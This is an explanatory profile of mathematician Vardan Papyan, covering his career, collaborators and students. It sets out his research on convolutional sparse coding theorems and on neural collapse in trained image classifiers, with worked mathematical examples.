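# Vardan Papyan: his career and research, from sparse coding at the Technion to deep learning theory at Toronto

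## Posts, supervisors, coauthors and students

Vardan Papyan is an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. He works on the theory of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers. He worked on the mathematics of signals and images before he discovered neural collapse with X.Y. Han and David Donoho. Neural collapse is a regular geometric pattern that appears inside image classifiers late in training. In recent years he and his students have increasingly studied language models, the networks behind chatbots.

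### Career and present posts

Papyan studied computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He earned his bachelor's degree there in 2013, then a master's and a doctorate under Michael Elad, finishing in 2017. Until 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher under David Donoho in Stanford's statistics department, according to the University of Toronto, where he has worked since.

Elad is an authority on sparse representations, which describe a signal as a combination of a few elements from a large fixed collection. With Michal Aharon and Alfred Bruckstein he devised K-SVD, a widely used algorithm for learning such a collection from examples. Donoho is a statistician and one of the founders of compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a signal from far fewer measurements than its length would suggest. Elad and Donoho had already written a paper together in 2003, which proved conditions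 under which a practical algorithm finds the sparsest representation of a signal. So Papyan's move from a computer science department in Haifa to a statistics department in California was a smaller change of field than the department names suggest.

Papyan belongs to the University of Toronto's mathematics department and holds a cross-appointment in computer science. The university lists his interests as deep learning, machine learning, data science and signal processing.

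He also has a post at the Vector Institute, an independent AI research institute in the same city. Gormely (2022), in *Vector researchers recognized with awards*, called him a faculty affiliate, a looser tie to the institute than faculty membership. The Vector Institute later announced that thirteen affiliates, including Papyan, had become faculty members. The undated announcement places the promotions in "this year" and mentions an upcoming application round in January 2026, so the change came in 2025. The institute then had 55 faculty members and 106 affiliates. Members get priority on its high-performance computers, desk space for their labs and the right to supervise postdoctoral researchers there.

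The Vector Institute's 2026 profile of Papyan and his own home page both use the new title. His home page also lists him as a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto institute that studies the social effects of new technology. A biographical note in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) mentions a Discovery Grant and a Discovery Launch Supplement from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and support from Compute Canada, which ran supercomputers for academic use.

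### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Most of those numbers are the weights. The formula runs in steps, the layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and puts every sum through some simple fixed function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone). If *h* is the list that arrives at a layer, *W* the table of that layer's weights and *b* a list of adjustable constants, then the layer's output is

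σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where σ is the fixed function. That output is the next layer's input. A photograph enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, and the computation from there to the final output, layer by layer, is a forward pass. The list of numbers that the network has computed for an input at some layer along the way is the input's feature at that layer. Most of Papyan's work on classifiers concerns the last feature before the output.

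A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, plus a constant, using a separate row of weights for each class. Because this layer is so simple, the classifier can only work well if the earlier layers have already put cats in one region and dogs in another.

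The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Suppose a classifier with three classes gets a photograph of a cat and gives cat, dog and horse scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual method raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so here it is about 0.41. The training program works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, averaged over many examples. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

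Now suppose that training has pushed the cat score up to 4. The probability of "cat" is then about 0.94 and the loss about 0.07, though the answer was already right before. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores spread further apart, so training can go on long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. Neural collapse occurs in this late stage. A simpler loss, the mean squared error, averages the squared gaps between the scores and a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gaps are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is two thirds. Han, Papyan and Donoho later switched to this loss because its algebra is much easier.

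None of this guarantees good answers on inputs the network did not see in training. Its performance on such inputs is called generalization, and researchers estimate it on held-out test data.

A language model works as a classifier with a huge number of classes. The input is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and the classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more. The scores rank the candidates for the next token. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. We can therefore ask many of the same questions about a language model's features as about an image classifier's. One difference is that a text such as "She opened the" can continue in many ways, whereas a photograph of a cat has one right label.

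### Coauthors

In dblp, a bibliography of computer science, Papyan's coauthors fall into groups that follow his moves and barely overlap.

Papyan wrote the first journal article listed there, from 2016, with Elad alone, on restoring images from small patches at several scales. Yaniv Romano and Jeremias Sulam, also doctoral students of Elad's, joined Papyan on the main work of his doctorate. The four studied a model in which a signal is the sum of small patterns that can each occur at any position. They asked when an algorithm can provably find the patterns in a given signal, how to learn the patterns from data, and what the model implies about convolutional networks, then the standard type for images. Their papers kept appearing until 2018, when Papyan was already in California. He also wrote a separate article with Ronen Talmon about measurements of one system by several kinds of sensor.

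At Stanford he pursued two lines of work at the same time. In one, he worked with Donoho and a group that included Morteza Mardani, Qingyun Sun, Hatef Monajemi, Shreyas Vasanawala and John Pauly, training networks to reconstruct an image from a small number of measurements. This was close to both of his supervisors' earlier work. He began the other line alone, writing three single-author papers between 2018 and 2020 on measurements of trained networks, chiefly of how the loss curves as the weights change. This second line led to his collaboration with X.Y. Han, who took a master's in statistics at Stanford in 2018 and was a doctoral candidate at Cornell by 2022.

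Han, Papyan and Donoho published their discovery of neural collapse in 2020 and a mathematical treatment of it, for the mean squared error, in 2022. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2022) gave the later paper one of its seven Outstanding Paper Awards, from 3,391 submissions. Papyan had left his post at Stanford by then, but the three continued to collaborate.

Papyan's Toronto coauthors come from other parts of machine learning. Nicolas Papernot, also at the university, works on the security and privacy of machine learning, according to the Vector Institute. Papyan wrote with Papernot, Ilia Shumailov, Yarin Gal of Oxford and the student David Glukhov about whether anyone can reliably censor a language model's output. Papyan and Richard Zemel, a co-founder of the Vector Institute, worked with Benjamin Eyre, Elliot Creager and David Madras on how to correct a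 regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, when the inputs it receives in use differ from those in its training data.

### Students and teaching

Students are the first authors of nearly all the papers Papyan has published since 2023. His own list of students has nine graduate students, six undergraduates and two alumni. The list dates from about the middle of 2024, since it includes two students who were due to start that fall.

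Some students are listed under names that differ from those on their papers. Rupert Wu publishes as Robert Wu, and "Anton Gugolov" is Anton Sugolov. Robert Li, who finished a master's degree in 2023, may also be Jianing Li. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists a Jianing Li as Papyan's coauthor on a 2023 paper about residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The matching surname and year are not enough to establish that they are the same person.

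For a few students, there is more recent information than Papyan's list gives. Wu and Sugolov each name their next employer on their own pages, and Glukhov has an undated page from the first year of the doctorate. Zhang started a doctorate under Papyan in fall 2020, the year Papyan left Stanford, and was still working on it according to a newer page that includes a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The table covers everyone on the list who has published with Papyan, plus Robert Li. Entries marked "mid-2024" come from the list.

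| Student | Studies under Papyan | Subject of joint papers | Last known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Zhang | PhD in mathematics | Pruning (setting weights to zero); attention in language models | PhD student, late 2025 or after |
| David Glukhov | PhD in computer science, with Papernot | Censorship of language models and leaks of unsafe information | PhD student, undated |
| Daniel Eftekhari | Graduate | Giving features a bell-curve distribution | Graduate student, mid-2024 |
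| Haoming Meng | Graduate | Neural collapse with blended training images; similarity between layers of language models | Graduate student, mid-2024 |
| Quinn LeBlanc Fisher | Graduate | Neural collapse with blended training images | Graduate student, mid-2024 |
| Robert Wu | MSc | Neural collapse in language models | Together AI, from January 2025 |
| Anton Sugolov | Undergraduate, then master's in mathematics with Adrian Nachman | Similarity between layers of language models | Research engineer at Extropic, undated |
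| Murdock Aubry | Undergraduate | Similarity between layers of language models | Undergraduate, mid-2024 |
| Mustafa Khan | Undergraduate | Attention in language models | Undergraduate, mid-2024 |
| Benjamin Eyre | MSc 2023, with Zemel | Regression on shifted data | PhD student at Columbia, mid-2024 |
| Robert Li | MSc 2023 | None under this name | Cohere, mid-2024 |

The others on the list are the graduate students Dev Gokal, Jonah Mackey and Yuchong Zhang and the undergraduates Jackson Kaunismaa, Peter Ma and Charles Swaney. Three of the four known destinations are companies. Cohere builds language models in Toronto, Together AI runs open models for customers, and Extropic designs chips for computing with probabilities.

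Papyan won a 2020 Student Choice Award for Best Online Learning Experience. He and Kirill Serkh shared the 2022 Faculty Recognition Award of ARIA (Applied Research in Action), the yearly showcase of Toronto's master's program in applied computing. Students in that program do a research internship at a company with one supervisor from industry and one from the university, and the award honors the university supervisors for the time and care they give to it.

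The University of Toronto's *2022 ARIA Brochure* (2022) describes an internship the two supervised together. Siphelele Danisa, at the bank CIBC, built networks to check the market data that banks collect daily for thousands of assets. Existing statistical checks flag too many good entries as suspect, and the project aimed to cut their false positive rate by at least 10%. Danisa's best model cut it by roughly 65%. The project differs from Papyan's own research, which has produced few tools for a particular industry.

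### How the evidence changed

With each move Papyan came to rely on a different kind of evidence. At the Technion he mostly proved theorems showing that if signals have a certain structure, a given algorithm will recover it. No experiment can overturn a correct proof, but the proof can't establish whether real photographs have that structure. At Stanford he began with experiments. As he, Han and Donoho explained to AIhub, they first measure standard networks, look for regularities that keep turning up, and only then build a mathematical model to explain them. A pattern found this way exists in the networks they measured, but it may not extend to others. In Toronto he and his students also alter networks. For instance, they delete weights from a language model and check how much worse its predictions get, which comes closer to showing what a part of the network is for. The periods overlap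 in their methods. The award-winning paper of 2022 contains both measurements and derivations, and the work on censorship, though it is about language models, relies more on formal argument than on experiment.

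## Doctoral work at the Technion: theorems on sparse coding

Papyan's doctoral papers study signals that have a sparse representation. In this model a signal *X*, such as the list of brightnesses in a photograph, equals a dictionary *D* times a vector Γ:

*X* = *D*Γ.

Each column of *D* is an atom, a fixed pattern. Each entry of Γ gives the amount of one atom in the mixture, and nearly all the entries are zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations* (Papyan, Romano and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels and a dictionary of 256 atoms. If three atoms are enough to build the patch, six numbers can describe it instead of 64 pixel values, with three identifying the atoms and three giving their amounts.

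Pursuit is the task of finding Γ when we know only *X* and *D*. There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 15 atoms out of 2,000, too many to try, so practical algorithms take shortcuts. Thresholding, the crudest, keeps the atoms most similar to the signal. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, aiming each time to shrink the remaining error as much as possible. Basis pursuit looks for the Γ whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This is much easier than minimizing the number of nonzeros, and under the right conditions it gives the same answer.

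### When a pursuit must succeed

The shortcuts work better the less the atoms resemble each other. Scale every atom to length 1. The mutual coherence μ is then the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles and 1 if two of them coincide. The classical theorem, which goes back in part to Donoho and Elad's 2003 paper, covers any Γ with fewer than

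½(1 + 1/μ)

nonzero entries. Such a Γ is the only representation of its signal that is this sparse, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit will find it.

The uniqueness part has a short proof. The inner products of any *k* atoms with one another form a table with ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. If *k* is less than 1 + 1/μ, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so no combination of these atoms with nonzero coefficients can equal zero. If two different vectors, each with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzeros, gave the same signal, their difference would combine fewer than 1 + 1/μ atoms into zero, which is impossible.

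### From patches to whole signals

Learning an unrestricted dictionary for a whole photograph takes too much computation, so researchers would usually cut the image into small overlapping patches, process each one separately and average the results. Papyan's first journal article, on restoring images from patches at several scales, builds on this approach. But overlapping patches share pixels, so their results should agree on those pixels, and processing each patch separately ignores this.

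Convolutional sparse coding avoids the problem with a single dictionary for the whole signal. The dictionary consists of *m* small filters of length *n*, each copied to every position. Unfortunately the classical theorem is nearly useless here, because a filter and its own shifted copies overlap, and no choice of filters makes all the overlaps small. A known lower limit is

μ ≥ √((*m* − 1) / (*m*(2*n* − 1) − 1)).

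For 2 filters of length 64, this is √(1/253), or about 0.063. Then ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 8.5, so the theorem allows 8 nonzeros in the entire signal, whether it has 640 samples or a million. Papyan used this example in *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding*, a 2017 lecture for Stanford's STATS 385, and wrote "Very pessimistic!" beside it.

Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, avoided this limit by counting the nonzeros in each neighborhood instead of the total. Two atoms that do not overlap have an inner product of zero. A filter of length 64 overlaps only copies that start within 63 places of it on either side, which makes 127 positions including its own. So in the proof above, each row of the table has to account only for the active atoms in that neighborhood, which the paper calls a stripe. If the most crowded stripe has fewer than ½(1 +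 1/μ) nonzeros, no other representation of the signal meets that bound in every stripe, and both algorithms recover it.

In the example, the limit of 8 now applies to each run of 127 positions. If the nonzeros are 16 positions apart, a signal of length 640 can have 40 of them and one of length 64,000 can have 4,000, whereas the classical bound allows 8 in both.

These figures assume the lowest coherence that the formula permits. The two filters that Papyan and colleagues built had a coherence of 0.09, which allows 6 nonzeros per stripe, or about 30 in their signals of length 640. They ran both algorithms on random vectors with 1 to 300 nonzeros, using 500 vectors for each count, and found the guarantee far from tight. Theorems of this kind usually are, because they must hold for even the worst arrangement of atoms.

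Noise lowers the limit to ⅓(1 + 1/μ) per stripe, or 5 in the example. Below that limit, basis pursuit with the right setting picks no wrong atoms, and no entry of Γ is off by more than 7.5 times the noise in the noisiest patch.

The group also developed an algorithm that learns the filters from data. It splits the signal into slices, each the contribution of all the filters at one position. It then alternates between solving a small basis pursuit problem on every slice and correcting the slices so that they add up to the signal. An existing method such as Elad's K-SVD can update the filters. The algorithm solves the global problem using only local computations. If it starts from ordinary patches and stops after one round, it is the same as the older patch-based denoising method.

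### The forward pass as a pursuit

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, took the vector Γ and treated it as a signal in its own right, with a sparse representation of its own. Repeating this gives a model with *K* layers:

*X* = *D*₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = *D*₂Γ₂, and so on down to Γ*ₖ*₋₁ = *Dₖ*Γ*ₖ*,

where every Γ has few nonzeros per stripe. The atoms of *D*₁ might be short edges. Those of the product *D*₁*D*₂ are combinations of neighboring edges, which the paper calls molecules. In an example with handwritten digits, the same digit took 209 atoms from *D*₁, 47 from *D*₁*D*₂, or only 10 from *D*₁*D*₂*D*₃, whose atoms contain large portions of digits.

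Suppose we run the crudest pursuit, thresholding, on this model one layer at a time.

1. Multiply *X* by the transpose of *D*₁. Each entry of the result is the inner product of the signal with one atom.
2. Subtract a threshold β₁ from every entry and replace anything negative with zero. With a threshold of 1, the scores 3.1, 0.4 and −0.2 become 2.1, 0 and 0. The function is max(*z* − β₁, 0). ReLU, the usual fixed function in convolutional networks, is max(*z*, 0), so this step is ReLU with −β₁ as the added constant.
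3. Take the output as an estimate of Γ₁, and repeat both steps on it with *D*₂ and β₂ to estimate Γ₂.

For two layers the whole computation is

ReLU(*D*₂ᵀ ReLU(*D*₁ᵀ*X* − β₁) − β₂).

This is the layer formula σ(*Wh* + *b*) applied twice, with the transposed dictionary as *W* and minus the threshold as *b*. Because the dictionaries consist of shifted filters, the multiplications are convolutions. The forward pass of a convolutional network is therefore identical to layered thresholding. Discarding the negative scores does not limit the model, since a dictionary can include the negative of every atom. The paper leaves out pooling, a step in many networks that replaces a group of neighboring values with one.

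### Guarantees and the growth of error

If each layer has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzeros per stripe, where μ is the coherence of that layer's dictionary, only one set of representations fits the signal. Even without noise, the forward pass does not recover this set exactly, because thresholding shrinks the entries that survive and overlapping atoms contribute to each other's scores.

Under a stricter condition, though, layered thresholding puts all the nonzeros in the right places. Without noise, each layer must have fewer than

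½(1 + (1/μ) · |Γmin|/|Γmax|)

nonzeros per stripe, where Γmin and Γmax are the layer's smallest and largest nonzero entries in absolute value. The ratio can do a lot of damage. With two filters of length 64, entries that differ by a factor of ten bring the limit down from 8 to 1. Also, Papyan and colleagues proved this for a two-sided version of ReLU that keeps large negative scores, so the theorem they named after the forward pass covers a slightly different network from the standard one.

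The bound on the error grows with depth. If ε*ᵢ* bounds the error in any patch at layer *i*, then

ε*ᵢ* = √*pᵢ* · (ε*ᵢ*₋₁ + μ*ᵢ*(*sᵢ* − 1)|Γmax| + β*ᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the number of nonzeros in the most crowded stripe and *pᵢ* the number in the most crowded patch. Each layer inherits the previous error, adds some of its own and multiplies the sum. With four nonzeros in a patch, the inherited part doubles at every layer.

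Layered basis pursuit replaces the single thresholding step at each layer with a full basis pursuit. Without noise, it recovers every representation exactly whenever the uniqueness condition holds, however much the entries differ in size. With noise, it selects no wrong atoms if each stripe has fewer than ⅓(1 + 1/μ) nonzeros. Its error bound still grows by a factor of 7.5√*pᵢ* per layer, which with four nonzeros per patch is 15 per layer, or 3,375 after three layers. A follow-up by the same group, with Sulam as first author, avoids this growth by solving for the layers together.

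We can compute a basis pursuit by repeating a corrected thresholding step, and each repetition looks like a network layer. Ten layers with 50 repetitions each make a 500-layer network with shared weights. In the 2016 abstract, Papyan, Romano and Elad linked this design to residual networks. In the abstract of the journal version (2017), they mention only deconvolutional and recurrent networks.

The experiments in the paper used artificial signals built to satisfy the assumptions. Each dictionary consisted of a single filter shifted six places at a time and had a coherence below 0.005. Thresholding found the right positions in all three layers, and its error was indeed smallest in the first. Layered basis pursuit made no error. When slight noise was added, basis pursuit with the settings from the theory did worse than hard thresholding, which leaves the surviving entries unshrunk. Basis pursuit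 did better in the deeper layer only with hand-picked settings. In a five-layer test with very uneven entries, thresholding failed and basis pursuit succeeded, but the signal had nearly three trillion times the energy of the noise.

### Real images and trained filters

The two formulas match for any network of this form, because we can always call its transposed weights a dictionary. But the guarantees also require that the input is a sparse combination of the dictionary's atoms, that the same holds at every layer, and that the atoms are dissimilar. Training a classifier to give the right labels does not enforce these conditions.

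In the Stanford lecture, Papyan offered some evidence that real networks come close. Sparse coding of natural images produces filters like those in the first layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. He also cited measurements of the average coherence in the layers of a trained network. But the theorems depend on the largest similarity between any two atoms, so a single pair that is too similar can ruin the bound even when the average is low.

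Simon and Elad (2019) showed a more basic conflict for photographs in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images*. Photographs consist mostly of smooth regions, so a sparse description needs smooth filters. But a smooth filter is almost identical to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. For a constant filter of length 64, the inner product of the two is 63/64, and the bound then permits only one nonzero per stripe. With one atom 64 samples wide in every 127 positions, the atoms cannot cover the signal. Elad had also coauthored the original theorems.

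It also shows up in practice. Simon and Elad removed noise from 12 standard test images with convolutional sparse coding and with plain averaging of patches, the method this global model was meant to improve on. Both used the same fixed cosine patterns. At a medium noise level, convolutional sparse coding reached 25.78 decibels and patch averaging 28.73, so the global model had about twice the squared error. Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018), in *Variations on the CSC model*, had already found that on a natural image the model relied mostly on the constant atom, while about 70% of positions had no active atom.

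To fix this, Simon and Elad placed the filters only every few pixels, which lowers the coherence, as the 2016 paper had argued, and averaged the results over all possible starting points. With filters 11 pixels wide and a spacing of 10, the score rose to 28.88. They then trained a network, CSCNet, based on this method. On another set of images with the same noise, it scored 29.11 decibels with 63,700 parameters, while DnCNN, a leading denoising network, scored 29.22 with 556,032. So the modified model is a good guide to building a denoiser, but this doesn't show that image classifiers work by pursuit.

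In the 2018 overview, Papyan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their theory. They call their worst-case analysis too pessimistic and note that labels play no role in it. They assume that good estimates of the sparse vectors make classification easy. They also say that a complete theory would have to explain learning, optimization and generalization, all of which are missing from theirs.

Others have taken up parts of this program. *Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018) analyzes when we can recover the active atoms in a deep convolutional model of this kind, and *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) also draws on the multi-layer papers. The signs of direct influence are weaker in 2025 and 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) cites the theorem on local counts, and *Learning Compositional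 Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) cites the follow-up on multi-layer pursuit, but these citations don't necessarily mean that the papers build on those results. Sparse coding in general is widely used. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to break a network's features into a few interpretable atoms, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that this is a form of sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders are based more on the older single-layer theory than on Papyan's multi-layer model.

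## Work with David Donoho: measurements of trained image classifiers

At Stanford, Papyan turned from proving theorems to measuring standard networks. He first measured the curvature of the loss and then, with X.Y. Han and David Donoho, the features.

### The curvature of the loss

The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, so its entry for the weights θᵢ and θⱼ is

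∂²*L*/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

where *L* is the loss averaged over the training examples. The eigenvalues of this matrix make up its spectrum, and each gives the curvature along one direction in the space of weights. If an eigenvalue is near zero, the slope hardly changes in that direction.

Levent Sagun and colleagues had computed such spectra for networks with a few thousand weights. Most eigenvalues formed a continuous bulk near zero, and a few large outliers, often as many as there were classes, lay apart from it. It was unclear whether larger networks had the same pattern. VGG11, a common image classifier, has 28 million weights, so its Hessian has almost 800 trillion entries. To avoid computing the whole matrix, Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, used the Lanczos method, which estimates a spectrum from products of the matrix with vectors. He found the same pattern in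 larger networks, with about ten outliers on datasets of ten classes.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers*, traced the outliers to averages of gradients. The averages start from the gradient that an image of class *i* would produce if its label were *j*, weighted according to the probability that the network gives to *j*. Averaging over the images of class *i* gives one vector for each pair of classes, and averaging again over all the wrong labels *j* gives one vector for each class. With *C* classes, the inner products of these class vectors form a small *C* by *C* table whose eigenvalues nearly match the large outliers. Papyan checked this on three datasets, three architectures and 20 training set sizes, with 100 learning rates for each combination, for a total of 18,000 training runs.

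Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, refined this analysis with "knockouts", in which he removed the part of the matrix that comes from one kind of average and judged by eye which group of eigenvalues disappeared from the plot. With ten classes, the overall average accounts for the largest outlier and the class averages for the next nine. The averages over pairs of classes produce a cluster of about 90 smaller eigenvalues, which showed up clearly only on a logarithmic scale.

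In a simple layered network, the gradient at a layer is the product of the features entering it and the error passed back to it. So the class averages of the features also affect the gradients, and through them the Hessian.

### Four properties of a collapsed classifier

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last-layer features directly. They trained three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the thousand classes of ImageNet. They trained each of the 21 combinations at 10 or 25 learning rates, for a total of 480 networks, and for each combination kept the network with the best final test accuracy. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images.

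They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The terminal phase is the stage after the last training mistakes, but because some images have wrong labels, they counted it from a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

Let *h* be the feature of a training image, *m*ᵢ the mean feature of class *i*, and *m* the mean over all classes. The centered class mean is *u*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *m*. The last layer gives class *i* the score *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ. Papyan and colleagues found four tendencies as training went on:

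1. The features of each class shrink to their mean. If Σ is the covariance of the features around their own class means and *B* is the covariance of the class means around *m*, then Σ*B*⁺ → 0. Here *B*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *B*, so the formula compares the spread within classes to the spread between them.
2. The centered class means become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle: |*u*ᵢ| − |*u*ⱼ| → 0, and the cosine of the angle between *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ tends to −1/(*C* − 1).
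3. The weights of each class line up with its mean: *w*ᵢ/|*w*ᵢ| − *u*ᵢ/|*u*ᵢ| → 0.
4. The network's decision becomes the nearest class mean. The class with the largest *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ is the one with the smallest |*h* − *m*ᵢ|.

The value −1/(*C* − 1) follows from the rest of the second property. The centered means sum to zero. If they all have length *r* and every pair has cosine *q*, the squared length of their sum is *Cr*² + *C*(*C* − 1)*r*²*q*. Setting this to zero gives *q* = −1/(*C* − 1). The pairwise cosines of *C* equally long vectors cannot all be lower than this, because the squared length of the vectors' sum would then be negative.

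For three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the means are the corners of an equilateral triangle. For four classes they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees, and the figure needs nine dimensions. For ImageNet's thousand classes the angle is barely over 90 degrees. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

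In the limit, the means for cats, dogs and trucks are all equally far apart. This is surprising because cats and dogs look more like each other than like trucks, so one might expect their means to stay closer together.

The four properties are also connected. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two imply the others if the last layer is the best one for its features, both for squared error and for the solution that cross-entropy training approaches on fixed features. For the nearest-mean rule, write

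|*h* − *m*ᵢ|² = |*h* − *m*|² − 2*u*ᵢ·(*h* − *m*) + |*u*ᵢ|².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centered means have equal length. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest *u*ᵢ·(*h* − *m*), which also has the highest score once the weights point along the means.

They also showed why the simplex is a good arrangement. Suppose a designer can place *C* class means anywhere within distance 1 of the origin, and slight random noise, equal in all directions, is then added to each feature. As the noise shrinks, the simplex gives the lowest probability of a wrong decision. This result does not show how training finds the simplex, and it assumes the first property, the shrinking noise.

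Neural collapse also helps explain the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues. Papyan and colleagues argued that once the variation within classes is small compared with the class means, the eigenvalues due to the means must stand out from the bulk.

### Accuracy and robustness in the terminal phase

Test accuracy rose for 18 of the 21 combinations between the point when training error first reached zero and the end of training. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. The largest gain was for DenseNet on STL10, a dataset with few labeled images, where accuracy rose from 67.79% to 70.81%. Accuracy fell for the other three combinations, which were on harder datasets. DenseNet fell from 77.19% to 76.56% on CIFAR100, and on ImageNet ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%.

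These gains are weak evidence that collapse helps. Many other things change in a network during hundreds of extra passes over the training data, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of collapse. Papyan and colleagues also picked each network for its accuracy at the end of training, not at zero error, which biases the comparison toward the later figure.

They measured robustness with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. They used 100 test images for each combination and divided the size of the change by the size of the image. The median increase in this ratio over the terminal phase was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain.

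### Squared error and the central path

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, the paper that won the ICLR award, studied networks trained with the mean squared error. For any fixed set of features *H*, a known formula gives the last layer *W*\* with the lowest squared error. They split the loss of the actual last layer *W* accordingly:

*L*(*W*, *H*) = *L*(*W*\*, *H*) + the extra cost of using *W* instead of *W*\*.

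Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the extra loss is half the average squared difference between the outputs of *W* and those of *W*\*. The remainder, *L*(*W*\*, *H*), also has two parts. One comes from the spread of features around their class means and disappears only if the features collapse to those means. The other measures how far the outputs for the class means are from their targets, and reducing it pushes the means toward the simplex.

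Han and colleagues measured all three parts of the loss in three architectures on five datasets with ten classes each. From early in training, the extra loss was negligible compared with the other two parts. The part due to the positions of the class means shrank fastest, which suggests that the networks spread the classes out first and then compress each one. ResNet and DenseNet sometimes departed from these trends on STL10.

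The central path is the set of states in which the extra cost is exactly zero. Since real networks stay close to it, they studied training on the path itself, where the features determine the last layer. The quantity to follow is a signal-to-noise matrix,

Σ^(−1/2)*U*,

where the columns of *U* are the centered class means. It has *C* − 1 nonzero singular values, which measure how well the classes are separated in different directions. Each singular value ω obeys

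*c*₁ log ω + *c*₂ω² + *c*₃ω⁴ = *a* + *t*,

where *t* is training time. The positive constants *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the same for every singular value, and only *a* depends on where it started.

After a long time the fourth-power term dominates, and ω is close to (*t*/*c*₃)^(1/4). The separation of the classes therefore grows without limit relative to their spread, which is the first property of neural collapse. The growth is slow, since ω eventually doubles only when *t* increases about 16-fold. The differences in *a* matter less and less, so the ratio of any two singular values tends to 1. Centered means with equal singular values form a simplex, and the other two properties follow.

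This solution is exact for a simplified problem, which leaves out weight decay and assumes the features average to zero. The features are also rescaled continually to keep their spread within classes fixed. The rescaling leaves the predictions of *W*\* unchanged, but real training does not follow the same path. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) later proved that, for a related flow on the central path, variation within classes falls steadily until it reaches zero.

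### Proofs for whole networks

The biggest simplification is to treat every feature as a list of numbers that training can adjust directly, as if there were no earlier layers. Dustin Mixon, Hans Parshall and Jianzong Pi introduced this approach in 2020 as the unconstrained features model. The justification is that a large network can produce almost any features for its training images. Zhou and colleagues used the model in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) to prove that collapse is optimal for squared error and that the loss has no bad local minima.

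Such a model does not use the images, so the proof would be the same for photographs and for labeled random noise. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* and answered it for some complete networks. Their networks end in at least two linear layers, meaning layers without a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Weight decay balances the weights of neighboring linear layers, so the features can vary almost only in directions to which the last layer responds. Variation in those directions would change the outputs, which already match the labels, so the features of a class can hardly differ.

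They proved that gradient descent reaches this state if the first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, which would be 50,000 for CIFAR10. The simplex-like arrangement and the alignment of the weights require further conditions, such as a near-optimal solution.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers more familiar architectures, built from residual blocks. Suppose *L* blocks must together multiply a number by *e*ᵃ. Each can multiply it by about 1 + *a*/*L*, using a weight of *a*/*L*. Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so the total penalty is proportional to *L* × (*a*/*L*)² = *a*²/*L*, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper. A very deep network can therefore move its features almost anywhere with almost no penalty. This makes the free-feature model a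 good approximation after all, and Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution comes closer to collapse as depth increases, at a rate of roughly 1/√*L*.

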